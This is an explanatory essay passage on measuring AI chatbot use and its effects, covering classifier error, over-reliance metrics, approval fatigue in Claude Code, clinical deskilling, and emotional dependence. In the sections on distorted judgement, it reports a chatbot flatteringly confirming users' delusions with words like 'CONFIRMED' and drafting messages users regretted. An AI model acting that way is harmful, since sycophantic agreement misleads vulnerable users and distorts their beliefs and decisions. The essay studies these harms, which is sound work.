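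The ChatGPT categories have weaker support. According to the blog Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers tested their classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. The human labellers often disagreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46 for topics and only 0.13 for satisfaction. When people can't agree on whether a user was satisfied, comparing a model's labels with theirs is a poor test of whether the model is right. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the model's judgements with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is a better test but covers only users who leave ratings.

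Thoughtful Technologist suggests that the growth in non-work messages may result from how the messages were classified, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers applied one classifier to the entire period, and constant error rates would make a real change look smaller but couldn't create one. The error rates could still have changed as the messages did. If people now send more short replies such as "thanks" in the middle of work, the classifier might count more work messages as non-work. It made that mistake when Thoughtful Technologist tested it on an invented work conversation that ended casually.

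Another problem with testing on WildChat is that it contains more casual and creative use than real Claude conversations do. As a result, Anthropic found in 2026, some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened with ChatGPT, but a test on 149 WildChat conversations couldn't rule it out.

Even a perfect reader would sometimes have to guess at a user's intent. The question about the 4 a.m. check could come from a nurse on duty, a student revising for an exam or a worried relative. A model that must choose a category will choose one even when the conversation doesn't show which is right. In an example from Anthropic, a model asked for each user's attitude to running might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running.

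The conversation also ends before the nurse acts. Clio can count questions about skipped checks, but it can't show how many checks nurses skipped, or whether they first asked a colleague or another company's chatbot. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported the first results of a user survey, which it had added because it couldn't see Claude's effects outside users' sessions. Survey answers are imperfect too, because they rely on memory, but they cover things the chats didn't record.

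Results for one company's users may not hold for another's. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while in an Anthropic study it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude study counting only conversations that might involve a work task. Neither study would include the nurse's question if it went through the hospital's own assistant, since both left out business customers. Published figures therefore give a hospital at best a hint of what its staff might be asking.

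### Counting rare events

Classification errors that hardly matter for common topics can outnumber the true cases of a rare one. Suppose a provider wants to know how often its chatbot encourages a user's delusions, which happens in 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations. Its classifier, very good by ordinary standards, flags 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations (its false-positive rate).

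- True cases flagged: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- False cases flagged: 0.1% of 1,299,000 = 1,299
- Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 2,199 = about 41%
- Measured rate: 2,199 ÷ 1,300,000 = about 0.17%
- True rate: 1,000 ÷ 1,300,000 = about 0.08%

The measured rate is more than double the true one, even though the classifier missed 100 real cases. Measured trends are also wrong. If the true cases doubled to 2,000, the flags would rise by only 41%. If the number of true cases stayed the same but the false-positive rate rose to 0.2%, perhaps because users had started a new kind of role-play, the flags would rise by 59%.

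To subtract the expected false flags, the provider would need to know the false-positive rate precisely. A check of 200 ordinary conversations is too small to measure it, because it would usually produce no false flags whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.2%. Telling those rates apart would take 10,000 or more conversations with reliable human labels.

Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. Reading 200 would show that roughly 41% were real, or about 900 true cases among all the flags. Someone would still have to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. Sampling also means reading the conversations of people who may be very unwell, which these systems were meant to avoid. A company probably can't measure the rate of a rare harm reliably while promising that nobody will ever read a chat. It could ask some users for permission to read theirs, but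 those who agree may differ from those who don't.

Clio's groups are an even worse basis for counting how often a harm occurs. The instructions for naming groups slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff find problems but makes them look more serious than they are. Anthropic warns that a correct answer given without hedging may end up under a label such as "overconfidence", and that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. It advises giving the model a "nothing notable" option and strongly recommends against using group sizes to measure how common a harm is.

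### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

Companies choose which questions to ask about their own users, and they may avoid awkward ones. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

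Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code sessions from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The period METR studied included a model release so that METR could compare use before and after. The groups received descriptions, counts and percentages, but not the conversations themselves, and none of the data came from business customers.

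Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group description before handing over the results. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's descriptions, mostly because they described how users had got around safeguards. They withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. Under the agreements, Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy, but not because a finding was embarrassing. Anthropic also published the data that the teams received. These arrangements made the research more independent, although Anthropic chose the partners, all groups it already knew, and paid for and ran the analyses.

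The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. This is some evidence that people don't simply accept whatever a chatbot gives them, though they can adapt a text without checking its facts. The team also found that users varied in how much of Claude's output they understood.

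In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The direction of cause is unclear, since a cheerful user may draw a warmer reply. METR's preliminary findings suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These findings rest on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, which correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. Estimates can correlate highly with true times even if every estimate is double the true time, so the correlation is better evidence for the ranking of models than for the number of hours saved. Neither group had published its full write-up by early December 2026.

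All these findings depend on classifications that the researchers couldn't check against the conversations. The accuracy figures from 2024 don't help much, because they concern topics. Anthropic says that nobody validated the tool in that work for judging users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, and such judgements make up much of Oxford's study. Anthropic's researchers often spend weeks rewording a question until it works, but the outside teams could practise only on WildChat, because repeated privacy reviews of real data would have taken too long.

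The privacy protections held up well when Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the results and two weeks to identify someone. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will hide more of the small uses. Each study also drew a fresh sample, and the pilot didn't support following the same users over time. The Stanford team could therefore report how people worked with Claude in one spring, but not whether those people had become less careful since they started.

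## Measuring how far people rely on an AI's output

To find out whether people have become less careful, a monitor needs to measure how well they check outputs. The acceptance rate, the share of outputs that people act on, is the easiest number to get from a usage log. It does not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, so a monitor also needs separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

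- Acceptance rate = outputs accepted ÷ all outputs
- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose two teams of nurses each get 1,000 answers from the hospital's assistant, and 900 of each team's answers are right.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 890 | 820 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 30 | 100 |
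| Acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 1.1% | 8.9% |

The two teams have the same acceptance rate, but team A catches 70 of the 100 wrong answers and team B catches none. Team B also rejects 80 right answers, so it would make fewer mistakes if it accepted everything.

The three measures are linked. If p is the share of outputs that are right, o is over-reliance and u is under-reliance, then

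acceptance rate = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o.

Logs usually show only the acceptance rate. When 90% of the answers are right and the acceptance rate is 92%, over-reliance (the share of wrong answers accepted) could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The acceptance rate can also rise without any change in people's habits. If a new model raised the share of right answers from 90% to 95%, team A would accept about 95% of them while checking as before. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were right.

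Published figures on over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define it in different ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice from the AI and switches. This definition isolates the AI's influence by excluding mistakes the person would have made anyway. For example, it excludes a nurse who already thought a sick patient was fine before an AI assistant said so. But applying it requires knowing the nurse's first answer, which a hospital's logs rarely contain. The hospital could ask nurses to record a judgement before they see the assistant's, at least for some patients, though having to commit to an answer might make them more careful than usual.

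The denominators differ too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. This figure isn't directly comparable with team A's 30%, because it also counts cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI was wrong in a tenth of the cases counted, people followed its wrong advice 17% of the time.

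Most of these studies also tested people unlike nurses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) searched for studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Only 22 of the 729 search results qualified, and 20 of those tested novices. A hospital that wants to know how much its staff over-rely on AI will probably have to measure this itself.

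### Finding out which outputs were right

The most direct method is an audit, in which an expert judges a random sample of answers without seeing what the nurse did. The expert has to judge many answers because only the wrong ones can reveal over-reliance. If the assistant were wrong 10% of the time, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong answers, and if nurses had accepted nine of them, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Over-reliance is harder to measure when the assistant is more accurate, because the same sample would contain only about three wrong answers if the assistant were right 99% of the time.

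Auditors could save some work by checking every rejected answer but only a sample of the accepted ones. Each team rejected only 80 answers, and checking those would be enough to show that team A had caught 70 errors and team B none. Finding the errors the teams missed would still require a fairly large sample of accepted answers. An audit also lets another person see patients' records and nurses' work. An auditor who finds that a nurse accepted a dangerous answer has to warn the ward, even if that disturbs the measurement.

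The hospital can instead wait to see what happens to the patients. This doesn't require an expert's opinion, but outcomes may take years to appear and depend on much besides the AI. HMP Global Learning Network describes a 2026 conference report on cancers that doctors found between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The rate was 0.11% in the period when AI was in use and 0.21% in the period before. A single clinic would struggle to detect this difference of one cancer per 1,000 examinations. Other changes in care between the two periods may also have affected the rate, and the comparison can't show whether doctors checked the AI's suggestions. For serious errors, waiting is also hard to justify ethically, because patients are harmed before the outcomes reveal over-reliance, so the hospital needs a method that gives an earlier warning.

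### Planted errors and approval fatigue

When a tester deliberately writes a wrong output, nobody has to work out afterwards whether it was wrong. Anthropic used this method to study Claude Code, a programming agent that can edit files and run commands. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve each action unless the user has already allowed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for users getting so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention.

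Approval rates alone can't show that this happens. According to that article, users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. But if 99 requests in 100 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they review plans more closely. They may, but people can also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

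The planted-error test provides much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, so the over-reliance rate on these requests was about 86%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

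The vendor changed only the words on the screen, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, though being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check to replace most of these requests, so it had an interest in human reviewers scoring low. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

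The decline during a session is less certain than the low overall rate. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the planted command at random. Testers who click quickly might reach 50 requests more often, and part of the decline would then come from a change in who was being tested. Planting the command at a random point and having every tester complete the same number of requests would remove that problem.

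A hospital would find it harder to run such a test safely. It couldn't plant a falsely low risk score for a real patient unless someone stood ready to stop the nurse from acting on it. It could use invented patients in a simulator, but nurses may behave differently there. Planting errors also involves deception, and a nurse who suspects a test may start distrusting correct scores. The hospital could reduce the deception if staff agreed in advance to occasional unannounced tests, but they might then check the scores more than usual.

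### Whether experienced users check less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience of Claude Code, whereas the planted commands tested people within a single session. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A session can contain several turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

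One interpretation is that people become less careful because nothing has gone wrong so far, so they stop approving each action and step in only once a problem is obvious. Anthropic leans towards the more favourable interpretation that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it matters.

The interruptions are limited evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore increase somewhat when users turned approvals off, even if they caught the same number of mistakes. Some interruptions also don't correct a mistake. When Claude classified the reasons for a sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too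 much.

Longer turns also give users more to interrupt, so interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If new and experienced Claude Code users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. The comparison is only illustrative, because the study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

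The same study gives some support to the idea of better supervision. Users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 28 to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. People who delegate more can evidently get good results. But Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards.

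The planted-error test complicates both interpretations. If people who approve each action catch only about one dangerous command in seven, giving up manual approval may remove little protection. Users who watch the overall work might even catch more, but this is a guess because nobody has published the same test for users who supervise that way.

Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed newcomers towards manual approval. Some people may simply have changed the setting once they found it. The comparison covers only people who joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

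The share of harmful actions that users stop in time, measured at different levels of experience, would show whether experience makes people careless or better at choosing what to check. Anthropic could measure this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of users who had agreed to it, testing the same people early and late on tasks of similar difficulty. The share would fall over time if users were becoming careless. If they were getting better at choosing what to check, it would hold steady or rise, even as they approved fewer actions one by one.

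### Approval and effort in code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers over time, though without planting errors. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, and it covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

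Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They tried to rule out some other explanations. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, and approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

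Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But the number of comments doesn't measure inspection directly, since a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to write. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it can't establish that they let more errors through.

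It also shows a problem with using time to measure care. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests spent longer in a queue. Someone who saw only that increase could mistake it for more careful checking.

A log of active reading time would be better, and software can collect it with little effort. It works best for identifying reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the output, because nobody can read 500 lines of code in four seconds. Above that minimum, reading time is ambiguous, since an expert may find a mistake quickly and a tired reviewer may stare at the screen without taking much in. Logging also adds to the monitoring of staff, and those who know about it can leave a page open before clicking "approve".

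### Taking the tool away

People who rely on an AI for long enough may also lose some ability to do the work without it. A withdrawal test checks for this by removing the tool and comparing their performance with how they did before they started using it, or with the performance of people who never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group could use a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

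The way the researchers excluded participants probably inflated that gap. They dropped anyone who solved too few of the first 12 problems, but people in the chatbot group could pass by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without a chatbot and only 3% of the group with one, so the group without a chatbot ended up with stronger members. Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

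The remaining gap of 6 percentage points is more credible, but the group without a chatbot had just practised on 11 problems, while many in the other group had not, so the gap doesn't mean that people forgot how to add fractions in 15 minutes. In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without a chatbot. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although the groups had performed similarly on the first test.

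A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar difference. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Here too, those who asked for help may have been weaker to start with. People's performance with the AI also overestimated how well they did later without it, so a hospital that looked only at results with the assistant switched on could miss a loss of skill completely.

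None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether skills fade permanently. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews them together with a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who had AI help learned less about an unfamiliar software library. The paper concludes that such results alone don't establish lasting skill loss. Failing to learn something new is different from losing an existing skill, which would be the greater concern for a hospital with experienced staff.

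### The Polish colonoscopies

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI was on some days and off others, so the doctors regularly had to work without it.

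The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

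Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and concentrated less without it. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the records didn't capture.

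The results with AI switched on strengthen this doubt. In the same later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. If the tool helps at all, something else was probably lowering detection both with and without AI, such as a heavier workload or different patients. Budzyń and colleagues argue from the gap between 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it that AI may look better in randomised trials partly because exposure to it lowers detection in the examinations without it. Their data can't show whether exposure or something else caused the drop, because they had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

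The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, whose drop was small enough to be due to chance. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. With so few doctors, this may reflect particular people or centres rather than sex. Rates fell most at centres that started with high rates, as they would if some of those centres had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed almost the same.

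Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. That seems more likely. The cause makes little difference to a patient examined without AI, but it matters for the remedy, because a doctor can recover a habit of careful looking much faster than a lost skill.

Later studies haven't found the same fall, but none repeated the Polish design exactly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

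| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. For the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain after removal almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if doctors become less attentive while the tool is available and recover afterwards. The Norwegian measure also would not show whether doctors detected fewer very small growths.

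A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish situation, because examinations with and without AI continued side by side. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The study wasn't randomised, and ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss of skill. But a fall as large as the Polish one should have shown up if it were common and lasting.

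Some evidence points in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A temporary drop in attention is plausible, but a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is so far unproven.

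Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Adding centres that never use AI would help to separate the effect of AI from changes in workload and patients. Such trials would put patients examined without AI at a disadvantage. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about 80 more patients in every 1,000 would leave with an undetected adenoma if they were examined without AI. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable from the tool, so withdrawing it from doctors like them would be easier to justify.

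## Measuring emotional dependence and distorted judgement

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in many chatbot conversations an outsider can't tell. Suppose a user asks whether a partner who has stopped answering messages is being manipulative. An auditor who has never met the partner can't mark the reply right or wrong, and a tester couldn't plant an error in it either.

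Any harm may also take months to build up. One evening of confiding in a chatbot probably does no damage, but a year of such evenings might leave the nurse with fewer friends, even though each logged conversation looks much like the last. The nurse might also rate every conversation highly, because it is pleasant to be agreed with.

Emotional dependence means attachment to an AI system strong enough to displace other relationships or to cause distress when the system is withdrawn. Both signs appear mostly outside the chat. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on finding the site down. A provider can look for signs of dependence in conversations, ask users about it, or observe how they react when the chatbot becomes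 unavailable.

### Distorted judgement in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched the text of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone doesn't count unless it leads to one of these.

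A transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk of harm even if the doctor never misuses it.

| Potential distortion | How it might arise for the nurse | What counts as severe | Conversations rated severe |
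|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms, without evidence, that the partner is lying | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The nurse asks whether leaving would be wrong and adopts the verdict | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The nurse sends a break-up message that the chatbot wrote | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

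These rates count conversations that could lead to harm, not people who were harmed. Mild ratings were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

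Inside Clio, a small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. As with the earlier classifier for delusions, even a low error rate could also produce more false cases than real ones. If the model wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe for action distortion, those mistakes would make up more than half of the reported severe cases. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

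Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependency (being unable to get through the day without it) in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion generally increased with the severity of each factor. This pattern is useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but it doesn't establish that attachment causes distortion, since someone in a crisis may both become attached to a chatbot and ask it to make decisions.

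The summaries of the severe cases describe users who sought the responses they got and seldom pushed back on them. Some presented theories about being stalked or having a divine mission, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and they built on the reply. Others asked for the exact wording of messages to their partners and said they would send them.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had come to believe a distortion or acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. In the action distortion group, users wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This is the closest the study comes to observing harm. The researchers regard the figures as probable lower bounds, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable if the classifier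 raised few false alarms.

Users' ratings were a poor guide to these problems. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its values, but this was partly because the classifier used regret as a sign of these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, so ratings would not alert a provider to distorted beliefs.

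The same rated conversations are the only evidence on change over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period. In a sample of more than 500,000, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues decline to blame the new models, since the increase continued over several months instead of arriving in one step. They suggest that

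- more vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating it,
- users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and
- better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

They think several of these causes probably acted together. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics, though the people discussing them may have changed. Anthropic adds that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Since sycophantic agreement was the most common route to reality distortion, this decline is some evidence against the models being the main cause.

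The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the nurse who asked about a partner in March was asking about everything by December. Anyone monitoring dependence would most want to see this kind of change.

### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

OpenAI counts users as well as messages, which better indicates how many people are affected. The estimates below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

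| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside mental health experts review them, and used the guides to detect signs of these problems in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the guide separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

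The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Among any 800 million people, some will be suicidal in a given week, and some of those will mention it to whatever chatbot they use. To find out whether ChatGPT made things worse, OpenAI would need to know how those people were doing before they started using it, or how similar people fare without it.

Repeated estimates could at least show a trend, but OpenAI warns that later ones may not be comparable because its definitions and methods keep changing. OpenAI could solve this by running the old classifier alongside the new one for a few months. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. If the old rate for attachment still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

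### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Before late 2024, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It then ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

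Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

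On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused the changes.

The differences between conditions are better evidence because participants were assigned to them at random. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people with text, though these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. People assigned personal topics reported slightly more loneliness but less dependence than those who could choose any topic. The engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm or benefit from that extra time,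 so OpenAI can't learn from this result how offering a voice affects people overall.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper, reports that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for those starting levels, which helps but can't account for events during the month, such as a break-up that made someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

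The trial also included few people who were likely to be dependent. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had not measured dependence before then, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

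All four outcomes rely on self-reports. People can report dependence only if they notice it and are willing to admit it, and someone who considers a chatbot their closest friend may see nothing to report. The questions may also be the wrong ones. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence did not closely match how dependent young adults said they felt.

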